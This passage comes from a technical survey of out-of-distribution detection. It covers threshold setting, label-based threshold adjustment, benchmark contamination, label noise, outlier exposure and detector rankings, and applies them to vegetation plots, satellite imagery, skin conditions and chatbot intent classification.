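A threshold can fail even without an obvious change in conditions. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a system that detects coughs in sound recordings and rejects sounds too far from its reference examples. On validation data, a distance limit of 39.5 gave the best F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 82.0%. On the test part of the same data set, F1 fell to 34.3% because the mean distance for genuine coughs was 44.7, above the limit. Distance still separated coughs from false alarms fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.86, so a new threshold could recover much of the loss.

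Changing the threshold cannot help when the scores no longer rank outliers correctly. In *SABRE* (2026), the MCM detector scored 97.7 on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, but 31.2 on NCT-CRC, a set of tissue images. The energy score fell from 98.5 to 43.6. The paper calls these detectors inverted, meaning that they tend to rank the wrong inputs as outlying. Using a small labelled sample to infer the type of data and reweight the detectors raised the result on the tissue images from 51.8 to 76.3 with one image encoder. In one comparison in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), 93.7% to 99.3% of the images designated as OOD passed a threshold that keeps 95% of ImageNet images.

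A threshold set on one dataset sometimes works on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets thresholds on one collection of long factual answers by language models and applies them to another. Error rates stayed near their targets, especially when the target was low, although results were worse than on the original collection. The two collections pose similar tasks, which probably helped.

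In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options. Their method tries thresholds from strict to permissive on labelled data and stops when it can no longer show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among answered inputs is below 10%. With thresholds set this way, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on changed data when a learned score combined several signs of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 when the score was just the largest probability. Conformal prediction sets exceeded 10% in 9 to 14 tests, but their guarantee concerns a different quantity. Setting a separate threshold for each known type of data, with a stricter one for unfamiliar inputs, changed little. Saeed and colleagues note that no method can guarantee an error rate under unseen shifts.

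### Adjusting the threshold from human labels

Labels collected after release provide what known-class data lack, a measurement of how many real outliers the system accepts. Vishwakarma and colleagues use them to keep that share below a limit α, such as 5%, while rejecting as few known-class inputs as possible:

1. At first, an expert labels every input.
2. Once there is a threshold, the expert labels every rejected input and a random share r of the accepted ones.
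3. The system estimates, for each possible threshold, what share of outliers it would accept. An outlier found among the accepted inputs counts as 1/r outliers, because it stands for others that nobody checked.
4. The system adds a safety margin to each estimate and picks the most permissive threshold whose total is at most α.

Suppose that r is 0.2 and that experts have found 390 outliers among the rejected inputs and two among the sampled accepted ones. Those two represent an estimated ten accepted outliers, so the current threshold accepts about 10 of 400 outliers, or 2.5%. Adding a margin of 2 points gives 4.5%, so the system can look for a slightly more permissive threshold.

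The system checks its estimates continually and would otherwise pick a threshold that looked safe by luck, so the margin covers all thresholds and all times at once. When Vishwakarma and colleagues left it out, the system exceeded the limit. With the margin, they prove that the share of outliers it accepts stays below α with a chosen probability, once enough outliers have arrived. The proof assumes that the outliers keep coming from the same source. It still holds if π or the known-class inputs change, although such changes can increase the number of needless reviews. The experiments support the method but do not test the guarantee, because they use a smaller margin than the proof requires, with constants tuned on simulated coin tosses.

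The table gives the average number of inputs that experts had to label in simulated data before the system found its first usable threshold for a 5% limit.

| Share of outliers | Inputs before the first threshold | Outliers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The wait is about 354 outliers in every row. If 1% of inputs are outliers, experts would have to label about 35,400 inputs before it ends, which would cost about €70,800 in the running example. Getting close to the best threshold takes longer. With 10% outliers, the system needed 26,435 inputs on average before the share of accepted outliers was within 2 percentage points of the limit.

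Labeling a sample of accepted inputs is also expensive. The experiments use r = 0.2, so the system that accepts 94,350 inputs a day would need about 18,900 labels a day, costing €37,700. The 300 outliers it accepts each day cause only €12,600 of damage. Cutting r to 0.01 reduces the number of labels to about 940 a day, but the sample would include only about three accepted outliers, each counted as 100, so the estimate would be far less certain. The method suits systems with many outliers or very costly mistakes.

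When the type of outlier changes, old labels no longer give an accurate estimate of the share of outliers the system accepts. In one experiment with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the outliers changed from digits, house numbers and textures to other photographs after 50,000 inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues base the estimate on only the most recent outliers and treat a share clearly above the permitted limit as a sign of change. A short window detects the change sooner but gives the estimate a wider margin of error, which keeps the threshold strict. The system can also restart and send every input to an expert as soon as it detects the change, but it accepts too many outliers until then.

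*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also trains a new score on the outliers that experts have found, to improve the ranking as well as the threshold. The system adopts the new score only if it keeps clearly more known-class inputs than the old one, then sets a new threshold with the same kind of margin. A score looks better than it is when evaluated on the outliers used to train it, so the paper's proof covers a variant that sets the threshold using only labels collected after that training. In this variant, a new score can replace the old one only after the system has collected enough new outliers.

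## Testing a detector before release

To decide whether a detector is good enough to release, the builder must test it on inputs that were not used to build it or set its threshold. After release, the builder can use newly collected labels to correct the threshold.

### The test, step by step

1. Hold out whole classes. Train the classifier without some of its known classes and use their examples as outliers. The same people and equipment produced them, so the detector cannot pick them out by background or file format. Repeat with other classes, because the result depends on which ones are missing.

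2. Add unrelated inputs. Include objects from other sources and the products of faults, such as the black image that a covered camera sends.

3. Add known classes under changed conditions, with their correct labels. The best outcome for such an input is the right label, and the next best is rejection.

4. Fix the threshold on separate data. Keep the examples and outlier classes that set the threshold, or any other setting, out of the test.

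5. At that threshold, report the share of each known class that the system rejects, the share of each outlier class that it accepts, and its accuracy on accepted inputs. Give AUROC and FPR95 beside them.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures performance at the threshold the system will use. FPR95 is computed at a threshold chosen from the test inputs to keep 95% of those from known classes, but a threshold chosen from earlier data may keep 90% or 98% of them.

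Accuracy on accepted inputs depends on how many outliers the test contains. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 known-class inputs correctly, and the system rejects 50 inputs, including 30 that the classifier mislabelled. Accuracy on the 950 accepted inputs is then 880 out of 950, or 92.6%. If the test also has 200 outliers and the system accepts 60 of them, accuracy falls to 880 out of 1,010, or 87.1%. With 10 outliers and the same 30% acceptance rate, accuracy is 92.3%. The builder should therefore weight the outliers by their expected share in deployment.

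### Outlier sets that contain known classes

Most large tests of image detectors use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as the known classes and take outliers from other collections. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of twelve outlier sets, ignoring unclear cases. For eight of these sets, the table gives the share of inspected images that showed an object from a known class. SSB is the Semantic Shift Benchmark, whose outliers come from other ImageNet classes.

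| Outlier set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps come from the class lists. For example, Places has a class called hayfield and ImageNet has one called hay. Others occur because a photograph happens to include another object, such as a plate beside a table knife, and comparing class names would not reveal them.

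A detector that rejected every true outlier in Places, and accepted 95% of the images with known objects, would get an FPR95 of 56.5%. Counting images with known objects as outliers also favours weaker networks. In one photograph of a desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is a known class, and this counted as a mistake, while an older network that missed the pole got credit for rejecting the image.

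When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from their Places sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with the largest softmax output as the score and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance. Those images had hidden part of the difference between the two scores. Similar contamination probably also inflates GHOST's FPR95 on its two ImageNet-21K sets, which appear to be the SSB sets.

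Researchers built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, to replace earlier test sets. They checked every image themselves, using a network's top five predictions as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes. They chose varied and difficult outlier classes, so average scores on NINCO are useful for comparing detectors but do not predict error rates in deployment.

### Outliers that are too easy, and easy ones that still get through

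An average over outlier classes can hide classes that the detector mostly fails to reject. The best detector on NINCO, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to classify as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos. A test made only of textures and house numbers would not have revealed any of these failures.

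How easy an outlier set is to detect depends on the known classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances between image collections with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. House numbers were at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet. The usual division into "near" and "far" outliers also hid differences between detectors. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detection scores tied for best on the far outliers. When a middle group was separated out, one score led on that group and two led on the remaining far outliers.

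Testing on hard outliers cannot replace testing on simple ones, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while the largest softmax output rejected them all. Scores based on the angle between feature vectors were more reliable, but still failed several sets on 7 of the 26 networks. These tests take little compute, and a blocked lens is a common fault, so a builder has little reason to skip them.

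### Tuning on the test outliers

A builder who tries several detector settings on the test outliers and reports the best result will overstate the detector's performance. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error of 1 point, the best will look about 1.9 points better than it is.

The gain can be much larger when a setting really does suit the test outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed this with the Mahalanobis distance in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They kept only the main directions of variation in a network's features, and for each outlier set they chose whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best on one set of unfamiliar ImageNet classes made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

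Researchers avoid this bias in several ways. Roady and colleagues tuned their detectors on random noise. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, used six ImageNet classes as outliers for tuning and another six for testing. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used only known-class data. Of the three methods, splitting the outlier classes gives the most realistic settings, as long as the builder has enough of them.

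### Wrong labels in the training data

Public benchmarks have unusually clean labels. To test how much detectors depend on clean labels, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained 396 classifiers on image collections whose labels were correct, contained real human errors or contained artificial errors. They applied 20 detection scores to each classifier and tested them on seven outlier sets, always evaluating with correct labels. When 9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all scores and networks fell by more than 5%.

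The table shows AUROC for five of the scores on CIFAR-10 with human errors.

| Score | Correct labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature correlations (GRAM) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Largest softmax output | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| OpenMax | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

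Each figure is a score's best result across the networks tested, so all the figures are optimistic. Scores that measure distances between features performed better than those that use the class outputs. OpenMax, the only one of the 20 detectors with an outlier output, ranked sixteenth overall. It worked better when its class averages came from the full training set, including wrong labels, than when they came from a smaller set with correct labels.

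Many scores reach their AUROC largely by separating outliers from known-class inputs that the classifier labels correctly. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared outliers only with misclassified known-class inputs, the largest softmax output had a median AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Four of the 20 scores reached 0.6. A detector therefore appears to get worse at finding outliers as its classifier makes more mistakes, even if it scores each kind of input as before.

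A builder may want the detector to reject misclassified inputs, since this raises accuracy on the inputs it accepts. But the test should count these rejections separately from rejected outliers, because the two lead to different repairs. Most published studies compare outliers with all in-distribution inputs, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use only the correctly classified ones.

### Outlier exposure in larger tests

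Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uniform outputs for training outliers, scores almost perfectly in some small tests but does not always beat ordinary training. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) applied it to CIFAR-10, with 300,000 random images as training outliers. With the largest class score used for detection, its average AUROC on six other image collections was 0.986, compared with 0.944 for ordinary training. When the outliers to be detected were held-out classes of TinyImageNet, its AUROC was 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 of ordinary training.

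The comparison was repeated with a larger network, ResNet-50. The training outliers came from Places or from YFCC15M, a large collection of web photographs. The table gives AUROC with the largest class score used as the detection score.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Exposure to Places | Exposure to YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classes, easy | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Other ImageNet classes, hard | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
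| Held-out bird species, hard | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Held-out car models, hard | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Held-out aircraft models, hard | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Known classes, artistic versions | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Outlier exposure helped only on the ImageNet classes, and only with Places. Wang and colleagues found that performance was worse on sets of test outliers that lay farther from the training outliers in feature space. Training on landscape photographs probably does little to help a network detect an unfamiliar model of aircraft.

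The ImageNet rows need careful interpretation because they use the SSB sets, and 53.4% of the images in the easy set show known classes. If the networks had scored those images like ordinary known-class inputs, AUROC could not have exceeded about 1 − 0.534/2, or 0.73. It was about 0.80, so the networks must have scored many of the known objects as unusual. A network that recognised those objects better could get a lower AUROC.

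The last two rows measure whether the network detects a change in conditions, which is useful only if its labels have become unreliable. Wang and colleagues therefore propose outlier-aware accuracy, which counts an input as a success if the system accepts it with the right label, or if the system rejects an OOD input that it would have mislabeled. With the largest softmax output as the score, this accuracy averaged 0.661 across thresholds for ordinary training and 0.623 for outlier exposure with YFCC15M.

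The study did not include a network with an outlier class. Ideal networks of both kinds depend on the same training outliers, so a network with an outlier class would probably also detect outliers less well when the training outliers differ from the test outliers, but nobody has shown this at the same scale.

### Whether any ranking holds

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) was an early attempt to determine which detector is best. It tested nearly 40 methods, and combinations of them, on ImageNet-1K. Unlike the first version of OpenOOD, it also used an existing "full-spectrum" test, which covers both outlier detection and correct labelling under changed conditions. The OpenOOD benchmark includes OpenMax, one of the 20 scores that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took from it.

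Later comparisons have not produced a stable ranking. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on two main types of network and four sets of known classes. They reported groups of statistically tied winners, which changed with the network, the training method and the distance of the outliers. They also describe a study in which Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to 56 ImageNet networks that had the same design and differed only in training, and no detector was best for all of them.

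On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of scores did about as well as a shortlist of the same length predicted from each network's training features.

The most consistent recent result comes from *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025). A network computes a class score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the products, so features with weights near zero have almost no effect, even when they reveal an outlier. COSTARR joins the features and the weighted features into one vector, then uses the angle between this vector and the average vector for the predicted class to measure their similarity. It rescales this similarity and the class score to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies them.

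Suppose a class has weights of 1 and 0 and a typical member has features (5, 0). An input with features (5, 5) gets the same class score of 5. Its long vector is (5, 5, 5, 0) instead of (5, 0, 5, 0), which lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.91.

The test follows the fourth step above. For each method, Rabinowitz and colleagues set the threshold on 10,000 newer photographs of the ImageNet classes and 10,000 outliers from OpenImage-O, then applied it to other images. The table gives overall accuracy at that threshold on known-class inputs and NINCO outliers. PostMax divides the largest class score by the length of the feature vector, and SCALE rescales the features before computing the class scores.

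| Network | SCALE | Largest softmax output | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.555 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.689 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.682 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR came first in all 20 combinations of network and outlier set, although its lead over PostMax on ConvNeXtV2-H was tiny. One of the four outlier sets was the rest of OpenImage-O, which had also supplied outliers for setting the threshold. The order of the other methods varied, and the largest softmax output beat PostMax on ResNet-50. SCALE and NNGuide, which Rabinowitz and colleagues chose for their high positions on the OpenOOD leaderboard, did worse than the largest softmax output in 39 of 40 comparisons. Part of the reason may be that the test's measure also depends on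 labelling known classes correctly, while the leaderboard's detection scores do not. COSTARR's inventors ran the test, so its lead still needs independent confirmation.

Few of these comparisons include a method with an outlier output.

| Comparison | Methods with an outlier output |
|---|---|
| Roady and colleagues | OpenMax |
| Wang and colleagues | None |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | OpenMax |
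| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Deep Gamblers, whose extra output measures ambiguity |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | None |

None of the five comparisons includes a noise cluster or possibilistic c-means, but some of the results still apply to them. With the Mahalanobis distance and a single scale shared by all classes, the largest possibilistic membership has the same AUROC as the nearest distance, so the Mahalanobis row of the label-noise table applies to it. For a noise cluster, the match is only approximate because it uses the distances to all the classes. The comparisons provide no evidence on separate class scales or on thresholds derived from δ or η.

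### Unusual features, uncertain labels and unknown classes

Most of these scores measure how unusual an input's features are or how uncertain its label is. Li and colleagues argue that neither property is the same as belonging to no known class, and that better formulas cannot fix this mismatch.

Li and colleagues argue that training rewards a network only for learning features that separate its known classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as outliers. The features of cats and dogs overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The fur seals in NINCO also support this argument. A transformer trained on a longer list of classes that includes fur seals labelled 92% of them correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to tell fur seals from other classes.

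To measure how much known-class and outlier features overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate them, using examples of both. Their outliers included ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 31,807 hand-checked images from 637 classes. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but the result applies only to linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one might do better.

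Uncertainty about the label is not a reliable sign of an outlier. A photograph of several known objects has an uncertain label but is not an outlier, and scores based on the class outputs separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Outliers can also get confident labels. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of these scores was over 60%.

Two of the examples are weaker evidence of detector failure than they look. Li and colleagues report that detectors do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that its images often show zebras, a known class. Li and colleagues also report that a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted more than 95% of the pairs in another, SNLI. Both collections use the same three labels, so accepting those pairs may be correct.

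The argument also applies to distances from a class centre, including those used in noise clustering and possibilistic memberships. Li and colleagues give an example in which known-class inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and outliers follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by their value, so that only high inputs count as outlying, gives 0.921. The second ranking relies on knowing that outliers lie above the known class, which cannot be inferred from the known class alone.

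Ranking by distance would be the best choice in this example if outliers were equally likely everywhere. A builder who uses distance is assuming something similar about outliers, and can test that assumption with held-out classes.

An outlier class removes the mismatch in principle, because its ideal output is the probability that an input is an outlier. Li and colleagues call an extra class the most natural remedy, but say its training outliers must represent those met in deployment. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the known classes.

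The CIFAR-10 results in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* show that training on varied outliers can help a classifier detect outliers from other collections. Training and test outliers therefore need not match closely when both are far from the known classes. But the same training made the outlier output worse at detecting CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble those in CIFAR-10, as would be expected from Li and colleagues' argument.

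A builder can also change the features through pretraining. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many more classes generally helps, though the choice of pretraining matters. On NINCO, networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset did well, while five networks with other kinds of pretraining were surprisingly poor at detection despite having some of the highest accuracies on known classes.

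Their remaining objection is that, on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by over 10%. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images can make it uncertain about familiar objects that look different. An outlier class might do similar harm if the network assigns those inputs to it. The accuracy figures in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* come from ordinary test images, so they don't show whether this happens. A builder who trains a classifier with an outlier class should compare it with an ordinary classifier on the inputs from the third step.

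## Results on data from real deployments

The studies in this section use vegetation surveys, satellite images, medical images, requests to a digital assistant and traffic video. These data are closer to real use than collections of web photographs, but in each study researchers tested a classifier on previously collected data. None of the studies reports error rates from a system in daily use.

### Plots that fit no vegetation type

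Botanists record the plant species in a plot and assign the plot to a vegetation type. An outlier is a plot that belongs to none of the existing types. De Cáceres, Font and Oliva (2010), in *The management of vegetation classifications with fuzzy clustering*, compared fuzzy c-means (FCM), noise clustering and possibilistic c-means (PCM) on 531 plots from Catalonia.

According to *New article* (2010), a summary on a landscape ecology group's blog, each method had a different weakness as a classifier. FCM did not show when a plot belonged to no existing type. Noise clustering could leave too many plots unclassified. Botanists could not compare PCM memberships between types.

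FCM's weaknesses follow from its sum-to-one rule, and PCM's from its separate class scales. Noise clustering can reject plots that lie between two types, because such plots are often fairly far from both centres.

For example, suppose a plot is 0.85 from each of two centres, with δ = 0.8 and m = 2. Its membership is 0.32 in each type and 0.36 in the noise cluster, so the largest-membership rule rejects it. A botanist might call the plot a transition between two known types, and it would be wrong to count it as evidence of a new type.

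Transitional plots also affected the search for new types among unclassified plots. FCM was more sensitive to them than noise clustering was, and it produced fuzzier groups. PCM searches for dense regions, which are scarce when many plots are transitional. De Cáceres and colleagues concluded that noise clustering may be a good compromise, and it later became part of a classification system for New Zealand's vegetation.

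These results are hard to turn into an error rate because vegetation types are conventions, and whether a transitional plot belongs to a type depends partly on how the type is defined. Someone building a classifier in a similar field should have experts mark some plots as belonging to no type before running it, and count transitional plots separately.

### Land cover with half the classes missing

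Satellite images allow a more direct test, because researchers can leave a class out of training that they know is on the ground. *Exploring Fuzzy Local Spatial Information Algorithms for Remote Sensing Image Classification* applied eight classifiers to one Landsat-8 image of Haridwar district in northern India, taken in February 2015. It trained them on river sand, water and wheat, and used dense forest, eucalyptus and grassland as the outliers.

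A Landsat pixel covers 30 by 30 metres and often contains several kinds of land cover. The researchers therefore compared each pixel's membership in a class with the share of the pixel that the class covered in a reference map, which they made from a sharper satellite image taken nine days later. They measured the difference with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is 0 for perfect agreement and gives extra weight to large errors.

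Six of the eight classifiers also used the neighbouring pixels. FCM-S, FLICM and ADFLICM add them to FCM in different ways, and PCM-S, PLICM and ADPLICM do the same for PCM. The table gives the RMSE after training on three classes and the overall accuracy after training on all six.

| Method | Sand | Water | Wheat | Three classes together | Accuracy, six classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCM | 0.262 | 0.356 | 0.412 | 0.349 | 66.6% |
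| FCM-S | 0.227 | 0.336 | 0.459 | 0.354 | 69.0% |
| FLICM | 0.220 | 0.338 | 0.486 | 0.365 | 68.7% |
| ADFLICM | 0.249 | 0.358 | 0.472 | 0.371 | 68.7% |
| PCM | 0.203 | 0.358 | 0.382 | 0.324 | 63.2% |
| PCM-S | 0.050 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.212 | 50.4% |
| PLICM | 0.010 | 0.276 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 51.0% |
| ADPLICM | 0.016 | 0.243 | 0.240 | 0.197 | 43.9% |

With three classes missing, plain PCM had an error only 7% lower than plain FCM. The large improvement came from the PCM versions that used neighbours. When the training data included every class, those versions were the least accurate, and all four FCM methods beat all four PCM methods.

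On a pixel that contains none of the three known classes, the correct memberships are all 0. FCM memberships must sum to one, so the lowest possible RMSE on that pixel is 0.33, when each class has a membership of one third. If one class has the whole membership, the RMSE is 0.58. PCM memberships don't have to sum to one, so the RMSE can reach 0.

### Better context or a stricter scale

The success of the PCM versions with neighbours may owe less to the neighbours than it appears. PCM-S computes the membership as

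u = 1 / (1 + ((d² + a·s)/η)^(1/(m−1)))

where s is the average squared distance of the neighbouring pixels from the class centre and a sets their influence. The extra term is never negative. At a fixed class scale η, it lowers the membership of every pixel, including pixels of the known classes.

The researchers used a = 0.5. In a uniform area, where the neighbours are as far from the centre as the pixel itself, d² + a·s equals 1.5d², which has the same effect as dividing η by 1.5. They also chose a lower fuzziness exponent for PCM-S (1.2) than for plain PCM (1.5) in this test. The table shows the combined effect on two pixels in uniform areas.

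| Squared distance from the class centre | PCM, m = 1.5 | PCM-S, m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8η | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 4η | 0.06 | 0.0001 |

PCM-S almost eliminates the distant pixel's membership, but it also lowers the nearby pixel's membership below one half. This would reduce the error when half the classes are missing and increase it when none are, which matches the results. The researchers also noticed that PLICM removed much of the membership of genuine water pixels. A fair test of whether using neighbouring pixels helps would compare these methods with plain PCM at a smaller η. The researchers adjusted m, a and the neighbourhood size, but did not report this comparison.

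RMSE also favors low memberships when a class is rare. If a class fills 10% of the test pixels completely and is absent from the rest, a classifier that outputs 0 everywhere has an RMSE of 0.32 for that class. A builder who uses RMSE should include an all-zero classifier as a baseline and report the share of known-class pixels that the classifier being tested rejects.

### How the land-cover study chose its settings

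The study grew out of a master's thesis, *Local Convolution Information for Fuzzy Based Classifier* (Madhu, 2019), which explains how Madhu made the reference maps. Madhu ran FCM-S, FLICM and ADFLICM on the sharper image with all six classes to produce three maps, then averaged the accuracy over them. The reference maps therefore came from the same family of methods as half of the classifiers tested. This may have favoured the FCM versions in the six-class comparison, although the image used for the maps came from a different satellite.

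Madhu also chose the classifiers' settings by how well the output matched these reference maps, by visual inspection, and by a measure that needs no map. Using the same maps for tuning and scoring probably made the reported errors too low.

The tuning was also uneven, because all four PCM methods received new values of m for the test with missing classes, while the FCM methods kept the values that suited six classes. A higher m might have helped FCM on the outliers by spreading their memberships more evenly. FCM would still have had an error of at least 0.33 on a pixel without a known class, so the tuning affects the size of PCM's advantage on such pixels but not whether it exists.

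The study covers a single image of one small area, and the researchers did no significance tests, but they cite a similar earlier result. In *Estimation of sub-pixel land cover composition in the presence of untrained classes*, Foody (2000) found that FCM was most accurate when the training data defined every class, while PCM did better when some classes were missing.

Foody reasoned that missing classes cannot affect PCM memberships because these memberships do not depend on the other classes. This holds only if η is also independent of the other classes. In the Haridwar study, η depended on them because the researchers estimated it from FCM memberships. They list this dependence as a limitation.

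The problem is clearest in the test with wheat as the only known class. With one class, FCM gives every pixel a membership of 1, so the estimate of η becomes the average squared distance of all pixels from the wheat centre. Plain PCM then had an RMSE of 0.515 for wheat, compared with 0.382 when sand and water were also known. A classifier that assigned 0.5 to every pixel would have done better, since its error could never exceed 0.5. The three PCM versions that use neighbouring pixels had errors of 0.270 to 0.379. Estimating η from labelled wheat pixels alone would avoid the problem.

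In a further test, the researchers imitated a sensor fault by turning random pixels of the sharper image white. FCM gave these pixels high memberships in river sand, apparently because sand was the nearest of the three known classes. The white pixels almost disappeared from the PCM map. The researchers judged this by eye and reported no error rate.

Dwivedi, Kumar and colleagues (2012) tested FCM, PCM and noise clustering at various settings on satellite images from a coarser sensor. They reported an accuracy of 96.27% for noise clustering at its best setting, m = 2. This accuracy measures how well the estimated land-cover shares agreed with a more detailed image. It is not comparable with the accuracies from Haridwar, and it does not measure how often the noise cluster caught unknown types of land cover.

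### Skin conditions too rare for their own class

In medicine, outliers are often diseases that doctors know well but rarely see. A skin classifier may have thousands of photographs of eczema but only a handful for each of many rarer conditions. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used the rare conditions as training outliers.

The network has an outlier class for each rare condition in the training data. One part of the loss trains it to predict the exact condition, common or rare. The other part adds up the outputs for all the rare conditions and trains this sum to separate outliers from known classes. The sum is also the outlier score for a new photograph.

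Adding the outputs for the rare conditions matters when a photograph shows an unfamiliar condition that resembles several of them. Suppose the network gives 0.40 to eczema and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 to three rare conditions. Choosing the largest output would label the photograph eczema. The outlier score, which is the sum of the three rare outputs, is 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 on that score would reject the photograph.

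With separate outlier classes, the network also does not have to group a rare infection with a rare tumour. In the experiments, this design detected outliers better than earlier methods that used the same kind of training outliers. Better pretraining and ensembles of networks improved detection further.

Roy and colleagues put different rare conditions in the training, validation and test sets, so the network could not succeed by memorising the test diseases. This design is more demanding than testing on new photographs of the training outliers. It is also closer to clinical use, where the next unfamiliar disease may be missing from the training data. The rare conditions came from the same kind of medical data as the common ones, so the study also fits the earlier evidence that training outliers help most when they resemble the outliers in deployment.

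The researchers also weighted mistakes by their likely clinical effect, since missing a dangerous condition is worse than sending a harmless one to a doctor. But they used stored cases, so the study does not show how doctors or patients would respond to a rejected photograph. It also does not show how the network would perform on photographs from a different service.

*OpenMIBOOD*, by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark of 14 medical data sets in three groups. Each group includes known classes under changed conditions, outliers close to the known classes and outliers far from them. The researchers tested 24 detection scores that work on an already trained network, and found that results from ordinary photographs, including the rankings of detectors, did not carry over to the medical images.

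A hospital therefore has little reason to choose a detector by its rank on a general leaderboard. *OpenMIBOOD* tests scores added after training, so it doesn't show how an outlier class like that of Roy and colleagues would rank on the same images.

### Requests outside an assistant's scope

A digital assistant can serve only a fixed list of request types, called intents. Costache and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recognises "book flight" and "check weather" and then receives a request to play music. The chatbot should say that it cannot help, or pass the user to a person.

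Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a widely used test for this problem in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. The test has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, such as banking and travel questions, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them. Paid crowd workers wrote the requests, so the data only imitate real use of an assistant.

The researchers compared a trained outlier class with a threshold on the largest output. The table gives approximate results for BERT, then one of the strongest language models.

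| Method | Known intents labelled correctly | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | 97% | 40% |
| Threshold on the largest output | 96% | 52% |

Both methods handled known intents well but missed about half of the outliers or more. The outlier class was at a disadvantage in this comparison, where it scored worse than the threshold, because outliers were much rarer in its training set than in the test set. The training set had 15,000 requests with known intents and 100 outliers (0.7% of the total), while the test set had 4,500 known requests and 1,000 outliers (18%).

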